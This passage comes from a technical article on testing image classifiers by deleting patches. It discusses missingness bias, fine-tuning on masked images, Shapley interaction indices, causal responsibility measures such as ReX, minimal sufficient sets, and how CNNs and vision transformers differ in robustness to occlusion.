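To remove the surprise of the hole, Hesse and colleagues get the network used to it:

1. They start from the trained network, keeping its parameters as they are.
2. For each photograph drawn for training, they leave it intact with probability one half. Otherwise they pick one of the 16 patches at random and replace it with the baseline.
3. They train the network to give the correct label in both cases, for 30 passes through the training photographs and with small adjustments to the parameters. This takes about seven hours for ResNet-50.
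4. They run the deletion test on the fine-tuned network.

Removing one random patch from each training image with probability one half gives the training and test images the same mix of intact and damaged photographs. Computing the drop for all 16 patches takes 16 comparisons, each between the intact photograph and a copy with one patch missing, so the intact photograph counts 16 times and each damaged copy once. Out of every 32 training images, on average 16 are intact and one is missing each particular patch. If every training image were missing a patch, the classifier would be tested on intact photographs without having been trained on any.

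The worst-patch test differs slightly because it selects the most harmful of the 16 copies rather than a random one. But all 16 are still the kind of image the network trained on, so the mere presence of a hole is much less likely to cause an error.

After fine-tuning, ResNet-50's worst-patch loss fell from about 34 points to 23. The simplest reading is that the hole itself caused about a third of the original loss and missing information caused the rest. Accuracy on intact photographs hardly changed for most of the networks, but it rose by 4 points for BagNet-33, so for that network at least, some of the gain under deletion may come from the extra training. Training a copy of each network for another 30 passes on only intact photographs would show how much.

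### Did the network learn to compensate?

The objection to retraining applies here too, because the result may be true only of the new network. If the original network recognised ducks only by their heads, fine-tuning may lead it to use their feet as well. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they made three checks.

In the first, they compared the probabilities that the networks gave to the correct class. On average, these differed by 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50, by 0.028 between the two versions of VGG-16, and by 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16. They also compared heatmaps drawn with Grad-CAM, a method based on a network's last convolutional layer. The average difference before and after fine-tuning was 0.047 for ResNet-50 and 0.039 for VGG-16, compared with 0.193 between the two designs.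 Finally, they picked some channels (internal feature detectors) at random and found that the photographs that activated them most were much the same before and after fine-tuning.

The checks make it unlikely that fine-tuning replaced most of the network's features. They are less useful against the objection about the duck's feet, because a network that needs the head and one that can use either the head or the feet may give an intact duck the same probability and differ only once the head is removed. Comparing against the difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also sets a lenient standard, since the two networks have different designs and accuracy. Two ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points would have set a stricter one.

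Jain and colleagues provide better evidence. They retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the small image patches missing. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions under deletion far more often than before. For ViT-S, they dropped the missing patches' tokens in both training and testing, and retraining barely changed its behavior. If retraining mainly taught networks to compensate for lost patches, ViT-S should have improved too. This suggests that most of ResNet-50's gain came from getting used to holes in the image. The evidence isn't conclusive, since ViT-S may already have used so many parts of the image that it had little left to learn.

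The figures for ViT-B/16 fit this explanation. Hesse and colleagues filled its missing patches instead of dropping the tokens, so its input did contain a hole that it could adapt to, and its worst-patch accuracy rose by about 7 points. The gain was 12 points for ResNet-50, the type of network that holes affect more.

Sridhar and colleagues correct for holes without letting the network learn new features. They keep all its parameters fixed and add a final step that turns the logits z into corrected logits Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected output for a damaged image agrees with the network's own prediction for the intact one. If holes always push a classifier towards "healthy", for instance, b can subtract that push. The added step receives only the logits, so it cannot detect new features in the image, such as a duck's feet.

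On medical images, text and tables of data, the correction reduced missingness bias about as well as retraining the whole network, and sometimes better. So much of the bias is a consistent shift in the output, at least on these data. Medical scans vary much less than ImageNet photographs, and Sridhar and colleagues say it is not known how the bias depends on such variety. They also warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers. They suggest a reduced version that rescales and shifts each logit separately, which would need only 2,000.

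None of this shows exactly how much of the 34-point loss came from the hole. Fine-tuning recovered 11 points, but the hole accounted for less than that if fine-tuning taught ResNet-50 to compensate, and for more if grey squares still somewhat disrupt the fine-tuned network. Either way, the remaining worst-patch loss of 23 points is far more than a network that barely reacts would show.

### Why groups are harder to match

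Exact matching works because there are only 16 single deletions. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so 30 passes give about 38 million images, half of which have a hole. Each of the 16 deletions therefore occurs about 1.2 million times. If the same training covered all 65,535 groups of patches, each group would occur about 290 times, which is less than once for each of the 1,000 classes.

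Someone would also have to decide how often to remove each group of patches. If all groups are equally likely, only one damaged image in about 4,100 is missing a single patch, and about a fifth are missing exactly eight. The network would then train mostly on photographs with about half their patches missing, and rarely on ones with a single deletion. A test that removes patches differently, for example in the order of a heatmap, would no longer match the training images. Its masks would also depend on the picture again, and might reveal the label.

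As a compromise, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate W and b for each number of missing patches, from none to 15 out of 16, and apply the pair that most closely matches the number missing from the image. This takes 16 corrections instead of one for every group of patches. The correction depends on how many patches are missing but not on which ones, so an image missing two neighbouring patches gets the same correction as one missing two opposite corners.

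## What can removing several features together show that removing each alone cannot?

Suppose a network recognises waterbirds by two cues, the shape of a duck (a) and the water around it (b). Each cue has the value 1 while it is visible and 0 after a tester deletes it. Three simple models turn these values into a "waterbird" logit. The max model computes 4·max(a, b), so either cue alone gives the full score of 4. The min model computes 4·min(a, b), so it gives the full score only when both cues are visible. The sum model computes 2a + 2b, so each visible cue adds 2.

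| | Max model | Min model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both cues | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Output with one cue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Output with neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop from deleting a alone | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Drop from deleting b alone | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Drop from deleting both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Joint excess | +4 | −4 | 0 |

In the max model, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1", deleting each cue alone makes both look irrelevant, while deleting them together shows that they matter. But the joint drop is 4 in every model, so by itself it doesn't show how the cues combine. The joint excess, D({a, b}) − D({a}) − D({b}), compares the joint drop with the sum of the single drops. It is positive when either cue can substitute for the other. It is negative when the model needs both, because each single deletion then removes the whole score, and adding the two drops counts the same loss twice.

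A joint excess of zero doesn't rule out backup. Suppose one part of a network accepts either cue, contributing 2·max(a, b), and another part needs both, contributing 2·min(a, b). These add up to 2a + 2b for every combination of the two cues, so the network would give exactly the same outputs as the sum model, and no deletion of the cues could distinguish the two. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) makes the general point that the usual measure of interaction is synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel.

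A positive joint excess can also come from the grey squares that replace deleted patches. If a network works well with one grey square but not with two, deleting any two patches will have a larger effect than the two single deletions added together, whatever the patches contain. One control is to delete the duck together with a patch of empty sky. If that pair also has a large joint excess, the cause is probably the second grey square rather than the loss of a backup.

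### Shapley values and interaction indices

The usual way to divide credit among features is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes it as a random process that starts with every feature deleted, restores the features one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

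Two cues can be restored in only two orders. In the max model, the cue restored first gets a credit of 4 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2 across the two orders. In the min model, the first gets 0 and the second gets 4, so each again averages 2. In the sum model, each cue gets 2 in both orders. Both cues therefore have a Shapley value of 2 in all three models, so Shapley values cannot distinguish backup from teamwork here.

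This result follows from two of the rules that define the Shapley value. The credits must add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with everything deleted, which is 4 here, and features that play identical roles must get equal credit. Any other score that follows these two rules would give the same result.

Since a and b are either 0 or 1, the max model can be written as 4a + 4b − 4ab and the min model as 4ab. The ab term belongs to the pair, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two cues. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains that this way of sharing out joint terms characterises the Shapley value. Each cue gets 4 − 2 = 2 in the max model and 0 + 2 = 2 in the min model, so the Shapley values don't distinguish the two models.

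Shapley values are still an improvement on single deletion, because they give each cue in the max model a value of 2, while single deletion gives each 0. *MinShap* (2026) states more generally that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known.

To recover the information about pairs, researchers use interaction indices. For two features, the index is

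I(a, b) = f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

This gives −4 for the max model, +4 for the min model and 0 for the sum model. These values are the joint excess with its sign reversed, so the signs are easy to confuse. In *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), for example, a positive index means that features complement each other, and a negative one means that they are redundant.

With more than two features, the result also depends on what else is visible. The joint excess of a pair compares images in which all the other features remain. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over every possible set T of other features:

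I(i, j) = Σ over T of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ f(T, i and j) − f(T and i) − f(T and j) + f(T) ]

Here n is the number of features, |T| is the number in T, and f(T) is the output when only T is visible.

The averaging matters when there are three backups instead of two. Suppose the output is 4·max(a, b, c), where c is a clump of reeds. Deleting any one or two cues leaves the output unchanged, so every pair has a joint excess of zero. Only deleting all three lowers the output. The interaction index for a and b averages the bracket over two cases, 0 with the reeds visible and −4 with the reeds deleted, which gives −2. The index therefore detects a backup that no pair deletion from the full image could reveal.

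Removing several features together leaves much less in the image, and the artefacts of deletion are also likely to be worse. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore seems right to use a separate interaction score for each amount of surrounding context. A negative score can also mean more than one thing. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates the interaction index for pairs of an image patch and a word, and interprets a negative value as either redundancy or conflict.

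### Backup that exists only on the probability scale

All of these figures are measured in logits. Suppose a network uses three cues, each of which adds 3 points to the "waterbird" logit, while the "landbird" logit stays at 0. A tester deletes the cues one after another without restoring them.

| Cues left | Logit, waterbird | Probability, waterbird | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | waterbird |
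| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | waterbird |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 | landbird |

Each deletion lowers the logit by exactly 3, whichever cues are already gone. The first deletion lowers the probability by only 0.045, while the second and third lower it by 0.453 each. Deleting all three lowers it by 0.950, about seven times the sum of the drops from deleting each cue alone. A tester who looked only at probabilities would wrongly report strong backup among the cues.

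In an additive model like this one, removing several features together lowers the logit by the sum of their individual drops, so single deletions already give the full effect on the logit. But they can miss almost all of the group's effect on the probability or the predicted label. In the same way, two spurious cues together can outweigh a core cue even if neither could alone.

The difference between the additive and max models matters for predicting the effect of further deletions, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the label survives the loss of one cue. In the additive model, one deletion halves the logit, which is a sign that further deletions will change the label, but there is no such sign in the max model's logit.

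### When several causes are each enough

Deleting a single feature is a version of the old "but-for" test for causes, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails under overdetermination, when several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), illustrate the problem with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters made the difference. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by the but-for test nobody caused the victory.

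Their solution builds on earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. It applies the but-for test under a contingency, which is a hypothetical change to some of the other facts. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote would have been decisive. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the outcome depend on the cause in question. Each voter's responsibility is 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 for the winning side in the 6–5 election. If no contingency makes the outcome depend on something, its responsibility is 0.

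Here is the calculation for the duck in the max model, with the label "waterbird" as the outcome. We assume the model gives this label whenever its output is above 1.

1. Delete the duck alone. The output stays at 4 and the label does not change, so the duck fails the but-for test.
2. Restore the duck and delete the water. The output is still 4. The contingency has to leave the outcome unchanged while the duck is there, and it does.
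3. With the water still missing, delete the duck. The output falls to 0 and the label changes.

One other change was enough, so k = 1 and the duck's responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the water's is also 1/2. In the min model, deleting either cue alone changes the label, so k = 0 and each cue has a responsibility of 1. The two models therefore differ in responsibility even though their Shapley values are the same.

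In the sum model, each cue's responsibility depends on the threshold. With the threshold at 1, one cue is enough for the label, and each has a responsibility of 1/2, as in the max model. If the label needed an output above 3, each would have a responsibility of 1, as in the min model. Because responsibility depends only on whether the outcome occurs, it cannot distinguish a model in which one cue backs up another from a model whose output is high enough to stay above the threshold after losing a cue.

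In a deletion test, a feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that must be removed before removing this one changes the label. If 16 patches contribute equally to a margin of 4 and a tie counts as losing the label, all 16 must be removed to change it, so each has a responsibility of 1/16. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to measure a system's fault tolerance. If each component has a responsibility of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

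Their other main example shows a limit of tests that change only the input and observe only the output. Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. A causal model that includes only the two throws gives each a responsibility of 1/2. Once the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. A network could have the same structure, with later layers that use the water only when earlier layers have detected no duck. Its output would still be 4·max(a, b), so deleting parts of the image can show that the water is available as a backup, but not whether it contributed to the original prediction.

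### Responsibility for pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to images with a tool called ReX. ReX counts from the opposite direction, starting with a fully masked image. A pixel's "sufficient responsibility" is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains it and restores the original label when unmasked. A set counts only if no smaller part of it would restore the label alone. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives an example with parts larger than pixels. If one part is enough to restore the label, its pixels score 1, and if five parts are needed, their pixels score 1/5.

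This definition reverses the scores for the two-cue models. In the max model, either cue restores the label, so each scores 1. In the min model, the label needs both cues, so each scores 1/2. A high score means that a cue is enough by itself under this definition, but indispensable under Chockler and Halpern's. The ReX pseudocode instead sets k to the number of masked parts, as in the original definition, so it gives each cue in the max model 1/2.

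In the max model, the smallest sufficient sets are {a} and {b}, and the smallest set whose deletion changes the label is {a, b}. In the min model, the smallest sufficient set is {a, b}, and deleting either feature alone changes the label. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes the general rule that every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every set that can change the prediction. If a photograph has two sufficient sets with no feature in common, deleting any one feature cannot change its label, because a set that changes the label must include a feature from each.

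This rule applies to sets that guarantee the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains. ReX tests sufficiency only against a masked background. Kelly and Chockler prove that the rule still holds in that setting if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of the image never removes a label it already had. Their ladybug image, whose label changed to newt when a few more pixels were uncovered, shows that image classifiers need not be monotonic. Two separate sufficient sets are therefore good evidence of backup, but confirming it still requires deleting one set and checking that the label stays the same.

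A second sufficient set may not be a backup, because it can overlap with the first. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The rear tyre was enough for ResNet50 to predict "bus". Another sufficient set consisted mostly of the front tyre but also needed a small piece of the rear one, so deleting the rear tyre would damage both sets. Other images may have no second set. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which uses ReX on medical images, reports that multiple explanations did not occur in its datasets, although an approximate search could have missed some.

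### The number of groups

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) points out that calculating Shapley values exactly for n features requires all 2^n versions of the image. With 16 patches, that takes about a minute per photograph on a machine that classifies 1,000 images a second, but a finer grid of 196 patches needs about 10^59 runs. Testing every pair of those patches would take only 19,110 runs but would miss any cue with two backups.

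Finding the smallest group directly is no easier in general. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite a 2020 proof by Barceló and colleagues that finding the smallest set of features that can be altered to change a prediction is NP-hard for neural networks. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that seem intractable. No such method exists unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. The same problem has a fast solution for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions.

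That proof allows any replacement values, whereas most deletion tests use a fixed baseline. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows that finding the smallest sufficient set is still hard with a fixed baseline. Even getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any ε above zero. With n = 196 patches and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 116, so a guarantee of that kind would be almost useless even if it were available.

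Checking a proposed answer can be hard too. One run of the classifier shows whether a set of pixels restores the label, but showing that no smaller part of the set would also restore it may require testing all of its subsets. This is because a classifier that isn't monotonic can lose the label when one pixel is removed and regain it when another is removed as well. Chockler and colleagues prove that this checking problem is co-NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a fast general method.

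These results concern the worst case over all possible networks and images, so the search may be easy for a particular photograph. Still, they mean that when a search finds no small group of features whose removal changes the label, the tester usually cannot conclude that none exists.

Bassan, Huang and Katz show that averaging over many inputs allows fast approximations with guarantees for some versions of the problem, whereas such approximations are impossible for single predictions. But the result is a set of features that matters across the whole dataset. The duck may be anywhere in a photograph, so we would learn little about what the network uses from a fixed set of grid positions.

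### Search methods and what they miss

The simplest way to avoid testing every group is to test a random sample. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list typical numbers of trials: 1,000 by default for the public image version of LIME, 4,000 or 8,000 in the experiments with RISE, and 2,048 plus the number of features for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. If each patch has an even chance of being removed, a quarter of the trials remove both members of a backup pair, so pairs are easy to detect, but only one trial in 1,024 removes every copy of a cue that appears in ten patches.

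Summarising random trials with one score per patch also loses information. Suppose the tester fits a linear model to the outputs, giving every trial equal weight. In the max model, the average output is 4 with the duck visible and 2 with it hidden. The averages are 2 and 0 in the min model, and 3 and 1 in the sum model. The duck gets a weight of 2 in all three models, so the tester can't use the heatmap to distinguish them, although the individual trials contain enough information to do so.

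When patches are ranked by deleting them one at a time, cues that back each other up score zero and come last, so a ranked search has to account for combinations. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests the 14 combinations that leave some but not all of them visible. It then subdivides the rectangles that matter, leaving visible any partner they need, and repeats the process until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. It runs this procedure from 20 random starting divisions and averages the scores. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank image in descending order of score until the original label returns.

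The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels rather than exponentially. This reduction depends on Chockler and colleagues' stated assumption that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. An early step could discard an important pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones. They say this is possible, particularly with images designed to fool a network, but that they do not encounter it in practice.

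Greedy search deletes the patch whose removal lowers the score most, tests all the remaining patches again, and repeats until the label changes, which takes at most 136 runs for 16 patches. It fails badly when one patch can back up another. Suppose patches a and b together add 4 to the score as long as either is present, each of the other 14 adds 0.1, and the label survives while the score is above 2. Deleting a and b would change the label at once, because only 1.4 would remain. Greedy search deletes the 14 minor patches first, because removing any of them lowers the score by 0.1, while removing a or b alone doesn't lower it at all. The label changes only after a and b are deleted too, so the search removes all 16 patches when two would have been enough.

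Beam search keeps several partial groups at each step instead of one. A beam of five would barely help in this example, because 14 patches look more promising than a or b at the start. A beam of 15 would keep one of them and find the pair on the next step, but nobody knows in advance how wide the beam has to be.

The result also depends on the direction of the search. A greedy search that starts from a blank image and adds patches would find a or b immediately, since either raises the output by 4. If the output were 4·min(a, b) instead, adding either one alone would have no effect. Adding patches therefore makes it easy to find features that can substitute for each other, but hard to find features that only work together. Beam searches on photographs have used this direction to find several sufficient sets in the same image. Kelly and Chockler search in both directions at once, taking pixels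 in ranked order, uncovering each one on a blank image and masking it in the original. They stop when the uncovered pixels get the original label with enough confidence and the rest of the image does not.

Instead of choosing regions step by step, an optimised mask gives each one a transparency between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts all these values together to lower the score while hiding as little as possible. The adjustments usually follow the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in each region while the others stay fixed. In the max model, slightly fading either the duck or the water has no effect while the other is fully visible, so an optimiser that starts from the intact image may fade neither. Starting from a partly faded image can help, but the result then depends on the starting point.

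Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. This is much faster after training, but it explains the newly trained network rather than an existing one.

### Hidden backup in vision-language models

A recent experiment measures how much removing parts one at a time can miss, although it removes internal parts of a network, not image patches. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They showed the models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They used only the examples in which a model answered this question with the usual colour and a question about the picture itself with the visible colour.

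They then removed attention heads, small units in a transformer that pass information between parts of the input. To remove a head, they set its output to zero at the point where the model produces its answer. They checked whether the answer flipped from the remembered colour, red, to the one in the picture, blue. They removed heads one at a time, then removed the whole group they had identified as supporting the remembered answer. The table covers the two models for which they compared the flips from single and group removals example by example.

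| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 212 | 121 |
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the most influential single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the group of heads flipped about 145 answers. For about 124 of these, removing any single head was not enough, so testing heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect. In PaliGemma 3B, removing just one head produced much of the effect. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because removing the same groups changed only 2.4% and 0.8% of the answers when the question was about the colour in the picture.

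Some of what Lietzow and colleagues describe as redundancy may be the threshold effect of the sum model. Even when removing one head didn't flip the answer, it lowered the remembered colour's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logit points. If the lead were 5 points and each of 21 heads contributed 0.5, removing any one head would not flip the answer, but removing any eleven would, even with a joint excess of zero. Comparing the drop in the lead when the whole group is removed with the sum of the drops when each head is removed alone would show how much of the effect is real backup.

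The gap between 85.5% and 35.3% also means that we can't assume a result for one network holds for another. The aircraft classifier in which suppressing single components changed no predictions could resemble either model. Only removing its components in groups would show which.

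## How do classifiers behave when many patches are removed?

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested how well vision transformers classify photographs with missing parts. They divided each picture into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. They blacked out some of the patches and checked whether the network still gave the right label, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They removed patches at random, from the main object first ("salient" removal) or from the background first ("non-salient" removal). To tell object from background, they used DINO, a separate transformer trained without labels, whose attention tends to fall on the main object.

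With half the patches removed at random, the small transformer DeiT-S still classified about 70% of the photographs correctly. ResNet-50, which has about the same number of parameters, got 0.1% right, no better than guessing. With 90% of the patches removed, leaving about 20 of 196, the larger DeiT-B still got 37% right.

Removing many patches at random is a milder test than it sounds, though. When half the patches were removed, DeiT-B's accuracy fell only about 6 points, from 81.7% to 75.5%. ViT-B/16, a transformer of the same size, lost 24 points when Hesse and colleagues removed a single large patch, always chosen to do the most damage. Each large patch covers about twelve of the small patches used in the random test. Removing half the small patches at random hides all twelve in a given place less than once in 4,000 trials, so part of a duck's head nearly always stays visible.

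The salient and non-salient tests remove a share of DINO's attention rather than a share of the pixels, and half of the foreground attention may fall on a tenth of the pixels. When the tests removed half of the foreground or half of the background, measured by attention, DeiT-B's accuracy was 68.1% in one case and 71.3% in the other. Naseer and colleagues label these figures inconsistently, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which test. The tests also rank patches by DINO's attention, and a ResNet may depend on other parts of the picture.

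The transformers divide their input along the same 14 by 14 grid, so blacking out a patch removes exactly one of their units and leaves its neighbours untouched. To check whether this gave them an unfair advantage, Naseer and colleagues shifted the grid slightly, tried other patch sizes and blacked out scattered single pixels. The transformers stayed ahead, although the largest one, ViT-L, did much worse on the shifted grid. The gap between the two types of network became much smaller when the image was divided into only 16 large patches and many were removed. Naseer and colleagues think that such large holes remove every trace of the object, leaving little information for any network to use.

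Two of their other results suggest that the black areas reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than the missing content did. In one test they shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black image of the usual size, so the whole scene stayed visible but in less detail. DeiT-S still got 62.9% right on average, and ResNet-50 got 5.4%.

In the other test, they set values inside ResNet-50 to zero at random. Zeroing a quarter of the values entering its first block of layers cut accuracy to 0.14%. Zeroing three quarters of them just before the final averaging step left accuracy at 73.6%. ResNet-50 can evidently reach the right label from a fraction of its final values, as long as the values are zeroed after the earlier layers have run.

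### Hiding the hole from each layer

Layer masking, the method of Balasubramanian and Feizi, tackles this problem directly. When a convolutional filter straddles the border of a black square, it picks up a sharp edge that was not in the photograph. Filters tuned to edges respond strongly, and the next layer builds on that response. Layer masking tries to prevent this at every layer:

1. The layer receives its usual input together with a mask, which is 1 where the picture is visible and 0 where it is hidden.
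2. The method fills a strip just inside the hole. Each hidden position next to a visible one gets the average of its visible neighbours, and this repeats until the strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. The layer applies its filter as usual. In the new mask, an output position counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position.
4. The final averaging step divides by the visible share, so a picture with fewer visible positions does not get weaker values.

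The network's parameters do not change, so the test still applies to the original network, which is not true after fine-tuning.

The strip improves accuracy considerably. Averaged over several kinds of patches and orders of removal, accuracy was 0.39 with black filling, 0.45 with layer masking that padded the hole with zeros, and 0.56 with the full method. When the hole is small, the method also nearly fills it in. ResNet-50's first filter is 7 pixels wide, so strips from both sides cover 14 of the 16 pixels across a single missing patch, and the mask closes completely within a few layers. The strips contain only averages of visible pixels, so they leak no hidden content, but they do give the network a smooth guess at what is missing.

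With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy with up to half of the 16-pixel patches missing. Its accuracy averaged 0.58 over the full range of removal, from the intact photograph to an empty one, compared with 0.18 when black squares replaced the patches. The improvement was smaller when the patches were irregular superpixels, from 0.35 to 0.54 with one common method of drawing them. That fits the earlier finding that ResNet-50 mistakes scattered black squares for a maze or a crossword.

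Most of the 70-point gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S therefore came from the method of removal. Either network can usually name the object from half a photograph. Balasubramanian and Feizi still found DeiT more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking, but the two networks also differ in their training. DeiT was trained with heavy augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). Some common forms of augmentation paste in grey areas, and this kind of training also helped ResNet-50 with grey holes. So the original comparison varied both the architecture and the training.

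### Training in newer networks

Many newer image networks receive images with missing patches throughout training. *CODI* masks between 10% and 50% of the patches in half of its large training crops and trains the network to match what a second copy of the network computes for those patches from the unmasked crop. *Growing to See* (2026) also masks crops when it trains networks with the recipe of DINOv3, a successor to DINO. Images with missing patches are therefore much less out-of-domain for networks like these than they were for ResNet-50.

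Even the last step of a classifier can affect how robust it is to covered areas. One way to turn CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, into a classifier is to compare the picture with a written description of each class, which needs no further training. Another is to train a simple linear classifier on CLIP's output while leaving CLIP itself unchanged. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found the linear classifier markedly less robust to covered areas, although the image network was the same. Part of the difference arises because the scoring measures each classifier against its own accuracy on clean pictures, which was higher for the linear classifier. Training the whole network on the task recovered some of the lost robustness.

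Testing with real obstacles, such as one object in front of another, avoids the problem of artificial squares. *PoseBench* (2026) sorted real photographs by how much of the object's surface was visible and tested how well networks could retrieve pictures of objects in a matching pose. This task differs from classification, but the study covers more recent networks. DINOv2's performance fell the least between fully visible objects and those less than a quarter visible. A vision transformer trained with labels was among the networks whose performance fell the most, so transformers are not all equally robust.

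In the same test, DeiT III, a later version of DeiT, scored between 0.53 and 0.57 no matter how much of the object was visible. This flat curve can mislead, because the score was low even when the object was in full view and so had little room to fall.

### The smallest set that is enough

Accuracy curves show how many patches a network can lose on average, but not which patches it can do without. To find out, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for the smallest groups of patches that are enough by themselves. They call such a group a minimal sufficient explanation. Here it is a minimal sufficient set, N, and it has to meet two conditions:

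f(N) ≥ 0.9 × f(x), and f(n) < 0.9 × f(x) for every smaller part n of N

Here f(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the intact photograph x, and f(N) is that probability when only the patches in N are visible. If the network assigns goldfinch a probability of 80% for the full photograph, the patches in N must keep that probability at 72% or higher, and no smaller part of N may reach 72%.

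A 7 by 7 grid divides each picture into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A beam search starts from the patches that a heatmap ranks highest. It extends each partial set by one patch, trying each of the 15 best-ranked patches not yet in the set, then keeps the highest-scoring results and repeats until they pass the threshold. For the VGG network, 80% of the ImageNet validation photographs had a sufficient set of 10 patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. Taking patches in the order of a single heatmap found such a set for only about half of the photographs, which suggests that combinations found by search can be much smaller than a ranking implies.

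One reason a few patches may be enough is the way attention develops in training. *CODI* analyses a transformer that summarises a picture as a weighted average of its patches. Training changes the score behind patch i's weight in proportion to

πᵢ × uᵢ

where πᵢ is the weight the patch already has and uᵢ measures how much more of it would help. If two patches are equally helpful but one has a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.02, the first gets ten times the push. Once the favoured patches make the average good enough for the label, nothing in this part of the training forces the network to use the others. The analysis covers single steps under simplified conditions, so it does not predict how concentrated a finished network will be.

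It is less clear how often a photograph has more than one sufficient set. Shitole and colleagues show a goldfinch that VGG recognises with high confidence from any of three different regions. Across the whole dataset, they report that photographs have almost two sets with no shared patches on average, and that two is the most common number. But this contradicts their breakdown by photograph, in which 79% have only one such set and 15% have two. The search can also miss sets, and it found more when they widened the beam from 3 to 15. Some photographs do have separate sufficient sets, but the share could be anything from a fifth to well over half.

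### Several small sets, or a gradual decline

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) used these sets to compare 13 networks of similar accuracy. They took the first 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs, kept the 7 by 7 grid and the 90% threshold, replaced hidden patches with a blurred copy of the picture, and ran a beam search with a width of five.

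They then removed patches from each minimal sufficient set, one at a time and in every possible way, stopping each sequence of removals once the network's confidence fell below half of its confidence in the full image. They counted the subsets for which confidence stayed above various thresholds.

Suppose that a set has four patches. In one network, removing any of them brings the confidence close to zero, so the count is 0. In another, any three patches keep 80% of the original confidence, any two keep 60% and a single one keeps 30%. The count at the 50% threshold is then 10, made up of four subsets with three patches and six with two. These are the averages per photograph for five of the networks:

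| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Subsets keeping at least 80% | Subsets keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |

Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. The distilled DeiT-S learned partly by imitating the outputs of a convolutional network. The sets in the first column may overlap, so the numbers in that column are higher than those for fully separate sets.

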